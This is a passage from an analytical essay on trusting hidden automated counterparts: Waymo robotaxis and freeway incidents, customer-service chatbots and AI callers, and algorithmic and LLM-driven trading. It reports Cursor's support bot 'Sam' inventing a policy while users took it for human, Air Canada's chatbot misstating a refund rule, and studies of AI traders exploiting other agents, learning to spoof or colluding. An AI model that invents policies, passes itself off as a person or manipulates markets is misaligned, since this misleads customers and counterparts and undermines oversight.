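The Lyft cars also had to be ready to brake harder for human drivers than the Waymos did, at 0.65 metres per second squared compared with 0.39. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that human drivers "bullied" Waymos less, perhaps because Waymos drove more like people. The figures don't establish this, because human drivers in the Lyft data had to be ready to brake almost as hard for each other, at 0.61, so they may have treated the Lyft cars much like any other car. Local driving habits may also explain some of the difference, since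 Lyft collected its data only in Palo Alto and Waymo collected its data in six cities. The gap between 5.3 and 7.4 seconds is harder to dismiss, and someone used to one company's cars could easily expect the wrong thing from the other's.

This could go wrong when a driver merges. Suppose a commuter often joins a road ahead of robotaxis from one fleet, which begin braking half a second after he starts to move over. One morning he moves into a 7.6 m gap at 50 km/h, ahead of a similar-looking car doing 60 km/h. That car's driver assistance doesn't respond to vehicles entering its lane, so its driver has to notice him and brake.

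The car behind is closing on him at 2.8 metres per second and will hit him in 2.7 seconds if neither driver does anything. A robotaxi from the familiar fleet would need to brake at only about 0.6 metres per second squared to avoid hitting him, which its passengers would barely notice. If the owner takes 2.5 seconds to react, only 0.7 metres of the gap is left, and he must brake at nearly 6 metres per second squared, an emergency stop.

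If the commuter mistook the car for one from the familiar fleet, he misattributed its behaviour. If he knew it was another company's system but assumed that all automated systems brake alike, he overgeneralised. Either way, seeing someone in the driver's seat would not have helped him predict how soon the car would brake.

His experience may not justify such a merge even in front of the familiar robotaxis. If he regards a collision as 1,000 times worse than waiting for the next gap, merging makes sense only if the other car brakes for him more than 99.9 per cent of the time. After 200 merges without a failure, he could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. He would need about 3,000 such merges to bring that limit down to 0.1 per cent. This calculation assumes that each merge is independent evidence, but they are not independent because the cars share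 software.

### Average safety and the construction zone

The best evidence on how reliable these cars are comes from Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 expected of average human drivers. The count for Waymo's cars includes crashes that were other people's fault.

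Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, driverless Waymos crashed 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The estimate depends partly on the researchers' judgement, and it varies by city. According to Carrier Management, the crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

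The same study provides evidence on whether people run into automated cars because those cars behave unexpectedly. Waymos hit the car in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars. The second reduction is smaller, as expected, because a Waymo has more control over its own brakes than over the driver behind it.

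These two percentages explain why reports of automated cars so often describe a human hitting one from behind. Over a distance in which a human driver would hit the car in front 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times, a Waymo would hit the car in front about 9 times and be hit from behind about 60 times. The Waymo would be the car in front in almost nine out of ten of its rear-end crashes, even though people would hit it less often than they hit each other.

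If drivers do follow Waymos more closely or cut in more sharply, the extra risk may have reduced the overall benefits but has not been large enough to cancel them. In Waymo's latest figures, there were 88 rear-end crashes that caused injury, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected, while injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent fewer than expected. An earlier Waymo analysis, which ScienceBlog reports, found that other vehicles in Phoenix hit its cars from behind slightly more often than expected.

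None of these comparisons covers freeways. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them during the study period. Waymo's freeway rides began in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

Within six months, the company had to suspend those rides after the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area. SFist (2026) quoted a Bay Area passenger whose car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police gave chase. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which could lead a car into a closed lane. The June update changed both behaviours and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible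 construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Despite the changes, Waymo's driverless cars again drove into active work zones. One also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). A human driver would probably have understood what the officer wanted. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had allowed them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

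A car can have an excellent average safety record and still be dangerous in construction zones, because it drives so few of its miles there. Suppose that one in every 10,000 miles a Waymo drives is in a construction zone, and that it is 100 times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere. Its overall injury crash rate would rise by only 1 per cent, from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles, even though road workers in those zones would face the full hundredfold risk.

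Waymo's other recalls also concern particular situations. Roads & Bridges lists flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and chains, gates and utility poles. A driver who has shared city streets with Waymos for years may have good reason to rely on them at an ordinary junction, but she can infer very little from that experience about whether to follow one past a line of cones.

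## Customer service by people and by AI agents

In customer service, people rely on what a counterpart tells them and may not learn for weeks whether the company will honour it, whereas on the road they rely on what a counterpart will do in the next few seconds. A single complaint may also pass from a chatbot to a person and then to another machine, and the customer may not notice every change.

Companies seem likely to keep using both people and AI agents for customer service. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the payments company Klarna had rehired a few customer service staff because AI handled some problems, such as identity theft, less well than people did. Rogelberg (2026) reported in August that customer service jobs were still growing, particularly outside the US, even as more companies adopted AI agents.

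### One complaint, three counterparts

Suppose a woman's new sofa arrives with a torn seam, and she wants the shop to collect it and refund her. She needs to know whether the person or AI agent handling her request can make promises that bind the shop (authority), knows what she has already said (memory), gives correct answers (accuracy) and can make exceptions to the rules (discretion).

The customer starts with the chatbot on the shop's website, which tells her she has 90 days to claim. She assumes that this is the shop's rule, that the shop will honor it, and that whoever helps her next will see the conversation. She is probably right not to expect a chatbot to make exceptions, but her other assumptions are less safe. A language model can fluently state a rule that isn't in the shop's policy. The chatbot may have no power to issue a refund, even if a court would hold the shop to the chatbot's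 answer. The next agent will see her messages only if the shop has connected its systems.

A customer asks for a person, and Tom joins the chat. She assumes he has read her messages, works out his own answers and can make an exception. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. In early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 customer service agents on its shopping site Taobao an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution for each problem. Another 3,045 agents worked without it. Customers could not see the drafts. Agents with the assistant used its drafts in about a fifth of their chats, and sent them unedited about three times as often as they edited them.

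The assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but made no clear difference to how many came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new authority, because Alibaba's procedures still determined what they could offer. If Tom's replies become quicker and more polished, the woman may think he has more power to help her than he does.

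Tom may know more about the woman's past orders and contacts than she expects, since Taobao's agents had a panel showing each customer's orders and earlier contacts. But those agents also handled two or three chats at once. When they used the drafts, customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. If the woman gets a confident diagnosis, she might not send the photograph that would have proved it wrong.

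Two days later, she gets a friendly call to arrange the collection. She assumes the caller works with Tom, knows he agreed to waive the collection fee, and could be persuaded to honour the agreement if he forgot to record it. If the caller is an AI connected only to the delivery calendar, it may have no record of the fee and no power to waive it. It could book the collection correctly, and the shop could then charge her for it.

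A voice may also make people trust an answer more than they should. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the US used a simulated language model and rated its information as more accurate when it used speech as well as text. The woman would be safer asking for written confirmation that there is no fee, whether the caller is a person or a machine.

### A chatbot's refund rule

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a real customer who relied on a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

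Moffatt phoned Air Canada that day too. An employee estimated the reduced fare at about 380 Canadian dollars each way, but there is no evidence that the employee said whether Moffatt could claim it after flying. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket to Toronto, then another one home, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

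Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. He also found that Moffatt had relied on the answer reasonably, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (His own figures imply $670.88, because two of his totals are each $10 out.)

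Hidden identity did not cause this loss. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, so an "AI" label would have told Moffatt nothing new. But Moffatt did not know that such chatbots often get rules wrong. Someone who knew this would have taken a minute to check the link with several hundred dollars at stake. Moffatt also spoke to a person the same day, which didn't help, apparently because the conversation was about the price and did not cover the rule.

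### "Sam" at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that switching computers logged them out. According to Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), one user contacted support, and an agent named "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new policy. In the email, quoted by eWeek, Sam wrote that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription". The policy did not exist, and Fortune reported that no human was behind the email.

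The exchange reached Reddit, where other users took it as official confirmation and several said they were cancelling. dev.ua reports that Cursor issued a correction three hours later. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised for what he called "a front-line AI support bot", as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He added that the company had recently changed its login security and was checking whether this had caused the logouts. Sam's false explanation fitted a real problem, which must have made it easier to believe.

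The user who received the email seems to have taken Sam for a person. dev.ua says the programmer "had no idea that Sam wasn't human", and Fortune reports that some users complained about a lack of transparency. But the original Reddit post is gone, so the evidence comes from press accounts. Most of the people who threatened to cancel had only read Sam's answer second-hand. They clearly believed the policy, but that doesn't show whether they thought a person or an AI had written the email.

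Labeling the email as AI-written might have helped here, unlike in Moffatt's case. Support staff who don't know a rule usually ask someone or admit it, so a detailed email from an employee is fairly good evidence of company policy. An unchecked email from a language model is much weaker evidence. Cursor's customers used AI to write code and presumably knew that it makes things up. If they had known that an AI wrote the email, some would probably have asked for confirmation before cancelling.

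### When an AI agent answers first

The best evidence on ordinary service comes from a second Taobao experiment, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran with Alibaba in August 2024 and reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. An AI agent answered standard queries for 302 randomly chosen workers, who supervised it and took over when necessary. Another 345 workers answered all queries themselves. About 6 per cent of chats were simple enough for the AI.

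Customers with these simple queries gave ratings 0.41 points lower, out of five, when the AI answered first. The share who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the AI may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

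The AI finished only 35 per cent of its chats alone. Wang and colleagues compared each of the AI's chats with one that started similarly but that a person handled throughout.

| How the AI's chat ended | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| Software called in a worker because the query was beyond the AI | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
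| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Software called in a worker because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |

(The paper says that chats the AI finished alone were 64.6 per cent shorter, but this treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage. The lengths in the table correct for that.)

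On Taobao, workers who took over a chat from the AI after the customer became frustrated sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 when the query was beyond the AI. They also took the initiative less often, even though these customers may have expected a fresh start with a person. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as lost causes. Pay may have contributed, because the quality bonus on workers' other chats apparently did not apply to these.

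The ratings in the last row are low partly because of how the chats were selected. A chat enters that group only if the customer becomes upset, whereas the human-handled chat matched with it may have gone smoothly. The overall fall of 0.41 points is more trustworthy because it comes from the random assignment of workers, but it reflects 2024 technology. Current AI agents would probably need human intervention less often, although customers might not like them any better.

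Some customers wondered who was answering. Alibaba's software monitored customers for frustration because failed attempts could raise doubts about "the identity or competence of the service provider".

Customers with harder problems benefited slightly. Workers who supervised the AI switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Customers with simple queries were less satisfied, but the chats workers handled themselves made up most of the total, so overall ratings did not clearly change.

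### Callers who think a person is a bot

Callers also make the opposite error and mistake human agents for AI. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* retells Bloomberg's interviews with several call-centre workers. One is Jessica Lindsey, the agent mentioned earlier whose customers shout at her and hang up. She takes calls for American Express at the outsourcing company Concentrix. Callers often reach her after an automated system has frustrated them, and when she starts reading her approved script, they think she is another machine. Some demand to "speak to a representative". She coughs or giggles to sound human and asks what she could say to prove it, but this often has the opposite effect.

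Another Concentrix worker, Seth, estimated that about once a week a caller asks whether he is an AI. One customer spent 20 minutes questioning him, partly about his hobbies. Slashdot reports that agents in Australia, Canada and Greece have had similar experiences, and that callers mistake one government employee for an AI three or four times a month.

If Seth takes 40 calls a day, one accusation a week is about one call in 200. That rate would be low, but it would exclude callers who suspect him and say nothing.

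Shouting "representative" is a sensible way to escape an automated menu, but it wastes the time and goodwill of a person who is already on the line and may be able to help. A caller who hangs up probably has to go through the menu again. This is under-reliance caused by misattribution, since callers blame the worker for what the machine did.

Employers add to the confusion by controlling how agents talk. Seth said that workers could lose their jobs for departing from the script. Nell Geiser of the Communications Workers of America, a union, told Bloomberg that software can flag an agent for using the wrong words or tone of voice. AI drafts make it even harder to tell people from AI. When a Taobao agent sent a draft unedited, a customer who complained about talking to a bot would have been only partly right, because AI wrote the message but a person chose to send it.

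### What a firm gains by hiding its AI

The best-known evidence on concealing that a sales caller is a chatbot predates today's language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive scripted sales calls from chatbots or human workers. A student's re-analysis, Sisodiya's *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (2025), describes the offer as a 24-hour renewal promotion from a lending company. Of the six groups of customers, proficient workers called one, inexperienced workers called another, and chatbots called the other four. The chatbots disclosed what they were before the conversation in one group, after it in another, after the customer's decision in a third, and never in the fourth.

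Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as effectively as proficient workers and four times more effectively than inexperienced ones. Identifying the chatbot at the start cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 per cent. This is a relative fall, so if 20 in 100 customers would have bought from an unidentified chatbot, about four would have bought from an identified one. Customers who knew they were dealing with a chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

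Sales held up better when customers learned later that they had been talking to a machine, but customers who find out after deciding cannot take that fact into account. The title of Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* states the commercial lesson.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than people at persuading borrowers to repay overdue loans. Human callers who took over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment. The researchers suggest that borrowers may feel less bound by promises made to an AI.

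A firm can profit from hiding its use of AI while customers bear most of the cost of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 calls for a firm that earns $50 per sale. It makes 20 sales if customers aren't told it is an AI and four if they are, so hiding the AI brings in an extra $800. The AI also misdescribes the terms to one buyer in ten, who loses $200 as a result, and the firm repays one in ten of those buyers. When the AI is hidden, its errors cost buyers $400, of which the firm repays $40 on average. The firm therefore has no reason to spend more than $40 on preventing those errors.

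If the firm had to repay every misled buyer, it would have reason to spend up to $400 on accuracy. But it would still earn $600 with the AI hidden and only $120 with it identified. Liability can therefore give a firm a reason to reduce errors without giving it a reason to disclose that the caller is an AI. Many customers also won't pursue a claim. Moffatt had no lawyer and waited 15 months for a decision worth a few hundred dollars. Cursor lost subscribers much sooner after its mistake, but only because a customer had made the mistake public.

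Firms can reply that disclosure hurts customers too, by leading them to reject competent service. In the example, errors cost each buyer $18 on average after refunds, so customers as a group lose by refusing the offer if it is otherwise worth more than $18 to a buyer, and gain if it is worth less. Luo and colleagues showed that the chatbot was good at selling, but not that borrowers benefited from buying.

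Customer support is a fairer test, because customers arrive with a problem they want solved. When Taobao's AI finished a chat alone, customers came back about as often as after similar chats with a person, yet they rated the AI 0.86 points lower. They seem to have rated it lower even though it was equally effective. Wang and colleagues think the AI's communication style was responsible. However, some customers may have given up instead of coming back, and the chats that the AI could finish alone were probably easier than they first appeared. Customers' attitudes toward AI are also mixed. Claritics, a software vendor, cites a 2026 Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in which half said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier.

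The penalty for disclosure may also shrink with experience. In Luo and colleagues' study, it was smaller among customers who had used AI before. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* that disclosure cut truck drivers' responses to a dispatch chatbot by only about 11 per cent. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, labels helped players learn to prefer the more generous bots. Customers can't learn this way if firms hide their AI. But the first firm to label a good AI agent loses sales straight away, while its competitors share the benefit of customers' growing confidence.

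## Trading in markets shared with algorithms

Unlike a customer who suspects that she is talking to a machine, a trader on an exchange cannot ask her counterpart, because exchanges generally hide from other traders who placed each order. Her counterpart is likely to be a program. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for more than 70 per cent of US share trading in 2011. Most trading algorithms follow narrow rules and are much simpler than a language model.

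### What the order book shows

An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Traders see the prices and the number of shares, but no names. A small order book might look like this:

| | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $10.03 | 400 |
| | $10.01 | 200 |
| Offers to buy | $9.99 | 150 |
| | $9.98 | 300 |
| | $9.90 | 500 |

Orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Suppose a woman wants to sell 400 shares at once. She expects to sell 150 at $9.99 and 250 at $9.98, for $3,993.50 in all. If whoever placed the order to buy 300 shares at $9.98 cancels it just before her order arrives, she sells those 250 shares at $9.90 instead and receives $20 less.

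A clearing house stands between the two sides and completes the trade even if one of them defaults, so she hardly needs to worry about whether the buyer will pay, which was the problem that faced the bank manager at Hambros. But she relies on the displayed orders still being there when she tries to trade. She also relies on the price for information, assuming that a share trading at about $10 is worth roughly that to people who have studied the company.

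### Knowing that an algorithm is there

To measure how hidden identity affects a market, researchers have to vary whether an algorithm is trading separately from whether people believe one is. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006), whose experiment Bao and colleagues describe, did this in a prediction market, where people trade claims whose payouts depend on an event's outcome. Their algorithm made money whenever the prices of related claims were inconsistent. Some groups traded without the algorithm, some traded with it without knowing it was there, and some knew about it.

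Prices were less accurate with the hidden algorithm than with no algorithm. Grossklags and Schmidt think the algorithm took trades that people would otherwise have made, so prices reflected less of what people knew. Accuracy improved when the researchers announced the algorithm. People who knew about it bid more cautiously and closer to what the claims were worth.

The informed groups had also read about trading algorithms in general, which may have changed how they traded, so this result may not be due to hidden identity alone. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, removed this difference between groups. They recruited 216 men, mostly students in Jena, Germany, and put them in 36 markets of six traders. The asset paid a random dividend averaging 24 units in each of 15 rounds, so it was worth 360 units at the start and 24 fewer after each round. Markets like this usually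 produce a bubble, in which people bid the price far above the value of the remaining dividends before it collapses.

All the traders saw a word cloud of earlier participants' ideas about how a trading algorithm would behave. A third of them then learned that their market contained only people. The others learned that an algorithm might be trading, and one did trade in half of their markets. Comparing the two sets of all-human markets is useful because they differed only in what the traders believed.

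Bubbles were smaller in markets where traders thought an algorithm might be present. Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that this belief reduced bubbles at 20,000 to 1. Those odds are probably too high, because their statistical model allowed average mispricing to vary between markets but not the size of the bubble, and there were only 12 markets of each kind. The belief did not have to be strong, since only 13 of the 72 people who had been left in doubt said after trading that they thought an algorithm had taken part.

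People may trade more sensibly when they expect sensible opponents. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes an experiment that supports this. Each participant picked a number, and the winner was whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all pick zero. People picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them picked zero.

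Other experiments found no benefit from believing that algorithms were present. Jacob-Leal and Hanaki (2024), in *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?*, told some traders that they might meet a manipulative algorithm and others that they might meet a market maker, an algorithm that continually offers to buy and sell. Neither algorithm existed. The warning about manipulation at first slowed the price's movement toward the asset's real value, and both warnings made people's early price forecasts less accurate. In Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, a warning that did not describe the algorithm's strategy had no effect on mispricing.

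What people think an algorithm will do seems to matter more than the word "algorithm", as with drivers in the simulator studies. But this doesn't explain why the market maker, the more benign of Jacob-Leal and Hanaki's two imaginary algorithms, distorted early forecasts more than the other did.

Even traders with accurate beliefs may not benefit from the gains that algorithms bring to a market. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, replaced some human traders with algorithms that waited for others to accept their offers. Total gains from trade rose, but the remaining people were no better off because the algorithms captured the increase. Algorithms don't always earn more than people, though. Bao and colleagues describe one early experiment in which people earned about 20 per cent less than algorithms, and a later one in which people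 did better under most conditions.

### Language models as traders

An early study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found that language models traded close to an asset's real value and produced smaller bubbles than people do. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that this result depends on the model.

Their simulated market had six agents and ran for 50 periods. In each period, the agents forecast the next price, and their average forecast determined the current one:

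price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset is worth. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so even a forecast that is far too high nearly comes true.

In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people formed bubbles in five of six markets. When Saxena and colleagues filled each market with copies of one language model, four models formed bubbles in every run, one in 40 per cent of runs, and ten in none. They then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles when trading only with their own copies, but the mixed market produced bubbles in 26 of 50 runs.

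Google's Gemini-3-Flash always forecast exactly 60 when it was among its own copies. It also began at 60 when placed with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that tends to follow trends, but it soon started forecasting what the others would forecast. It earned 535.5 points a period, while the Qwen agents earned 387.9, and it made the market more volatile. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but it earned only 320.1 points, less than the Qwen agents.

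Gemini could exploit the other agents without knowing what they were, because past prices revealed enough about how they behaved. A label might have misled someone trading against Gemini, since anyone who had learned from the first market to expect steady forecasts from "Gemini-3-Flash" would have been wrong in the second.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets with 14 language models, none of which knew who its counterparts were. Prompts designed to suppress common trading biases made bubbles smaller, and prompts designed to strengthen them made bubbles larger.

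These simulations contained no people. In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) wrote that researchers still need to understand how humans and AI algorithms trade against each other. According to the slides, early theoretical work suggests that humans may keep an advantage in many cases.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by about 9 per cent, wiping out more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* Prices recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), completed the main official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

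At 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. About ten minutes later they began selling them. With few other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls this "hot potato" trading. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

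The fund's algorithm counted all of this as volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders resell the same contracts to each other until volume reaches 50,000, the algorithm tries to sell 4,500, although no new buyers have arrived who want to keep them. High volume usually means that the market can easily absorb a large sale, but here it partly meant that traders were trying to get rid of contracts they had just bought.

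As prices fell, automatic limits paused many firms' trading systems, and some firms withdrew from the market while staff worked out what was going on. At 2.45 p.m., the futures exchange's safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling for several more minutes.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. So many buyers and sellers had left that some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Market makers, who were obliged to quote prices, had posted these as placeholders and did not expect anyone to trade at them. US regulators banned such placeholders later that year.

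Hidden identity explains part of this. If the fund's algorithm had been able to identify the many trades between fast traders, it could have left them out of its count. Other investors also couldn't tell that the seller was protecting shares it already owned rather than acting on bad news. Some might have bought sooner if they had known.

But the fund could have set a minimum price without knowing anything about its counterparts. The firms that withdrew were reacting to falling prices and doubtful data, which would have worried them no matter who was trading. The five-second pause gave buyers time to return without revealing who they were trading with.

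Researchers still disagree about the fast traders' role. The CFTC and SEC staff said they added to the selling pressure. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual E-mini trades over four days and found that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. A later study by Albert Menkveld, which the broker Themis Trading quotes, used data from the fund itself and suggests that the crash came from the interaction between traders rather than from any one of them.

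These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the fast traders behaved as they always did, anyone who relied on them to absorb a sale, however large it was, had wrongly generalized from calmer days, when the traders also bought and resold quickly but other buyers were waiting. This is similar to expecting a robotaxi that is safe on city streets to be safe in a construction zone.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

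The order for 300 shares in the earlier example may have been spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand.

Suppose a spoofer displays fake offers to sell 5,000 shares at $10.03 and above. Other traders see far more shares for sale than anyone wants to buy, expect the price to fall, and cut their asking prices to $9.97. The spoofer buys 1,000 shares from them and cancels the fake offers. When the price returns to $10.00, he sells and makes $30, and a program can repeat this thousands of times.

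Navinder Sarao did something similar with E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. His program placed several large sell orders a few price levels above the lowest offer and kept moving them with the market so that they almost never traded. US prosecutors charged him in 2015. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

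Sarao's program was running on the day of the flash crash, and US authorities said his orders contributed to it. How much they contributed is doubtful, because he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and regulators explained the crash in 2010 without attributing any of it to him.

The CFTC's case against Sarao rested on the fact that many traders compare the number of offers to buy and sell when deciding what to do. This is sensible as long as most displayed orders are sincere. Spoofing exploits that reliance, and it works on both people and algorithms that read the order book.

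Other traders would have needed a lasting identifier on Sarao's orders, even a pseudonymous one, to notice that the same seller always cancelled large orders when the price came close. An "algorithm" label would not have protected anyone, because honest market makers also use algorithms and cancel most of their orders. They have to change their prices whenever the market moves.

Spoofing also harms people who never see the fake orders. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) estimated its effects using SEC announcements of enforcement cases, which reduce spoofing, and found that spoofing makes prices more volatile and trading more expensive.

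The law is harder to apply when nobody intends to deceive. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) shows how an algorithm that learns by itself which orders make money could learn to spoof, and finds that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour this. US law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, but a firm whose algorithm learned to spoof could truthfully say that nobody there planned it.

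### Labels only regulators can see

The European Union already requires labels on algorithmic orders, but other traders do not see them. Since 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has required exchanges to be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one, and who was responsible. Exchanges must give this information to regulators on request.

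Such flags help an investigator find out afterwards who placed an order, but they can't help a trader decide whether to rely on that order when she sees it. This makes spoofing riskier, and if fewer people spoof as a result, displayed orders become more reliable for everyone, including traders who have never heard of the flags.

Bao and colleagues propose that firms register each algorithm's code and a written description of it with the regulator, who would approve or reject it after experiments or simulations. This would suit an algorithm with fixed rules but work less well for a language model, whose trading depends on its instructions and on who else is in the market. For example, a regulator who tested Gemini-3-Flash only against copies of itself would have seen very steady trading and approved it, without learning how it trades with other models or people. Ouyang and Sui suggest that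 regulators set rules for the prompts instead, but prompts that reduce bubbles in a simulation may not reduce them in a market with other models and people.

MiFID II's flags also don't show when agents at different firms run on the same language model and might fail together, because each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making it worse. It also raised the possibility that an AI trader could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

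Goldstein raised a related problem at the 2026 forum. In experiments, AI traders have developed patterns of collusion and manipulation without communicating with each other. Investigators would find no messages between them, but could at least use flags to identify whose algorithms to examine.

### Why traders want to stay anonymous

If exchanges showed everyone what regulators can see, some traders would lose money. Suppose a pension fund needs to sell a million shares at $50 each. If others recognise its first orders, they can sell ahead of it and buy back later at a lower price. A 0.5 per cent fall before the fund has sold anything would cost its members $250,000. Large investors therefore split their sales into small orders and use algorithms to disguise them.

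Labelling orders "human" could expose ordinary traders as well. A person takes seconds to react to news and a program takes a tiny fraction of that, so the label would show fast programs which prices were likely to be out of date.

Being recognised sometimes helps small investors, though. Many US brokers send their orders to trading firms that know where the orders come from. These firms often offer slightly better prices than the exchange, because small investors seldom know something the firm doesn't. But this leaves the exchange with a larger share of well-informed traders. Market makers there protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices, a mild version of what happens in Akerlof's market for used cars.

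But anonymity also protects spoofers from the traders they deceive and makes it hard to learn whose orders stay in the market. As a compromise, Farjam and Kirchkamp propose reminding people that they share the market with algorithms, without identifying any particular order. This might have helped when algorithms were new, but most traders now take their presence for granted, and they would learn nothing from a general reminder about which algorithms they face.

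Anonymity is still much easier to justify on an exchange than on a sales call. On an exchange, a clearing house guarantees the trade, every trader sees the same prices, and a regulator can trace an order to the firm that placed it, whereas the woman whose caller promised her a valuer had none of these protections.

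## Military encounters with crewed and autonomous systems

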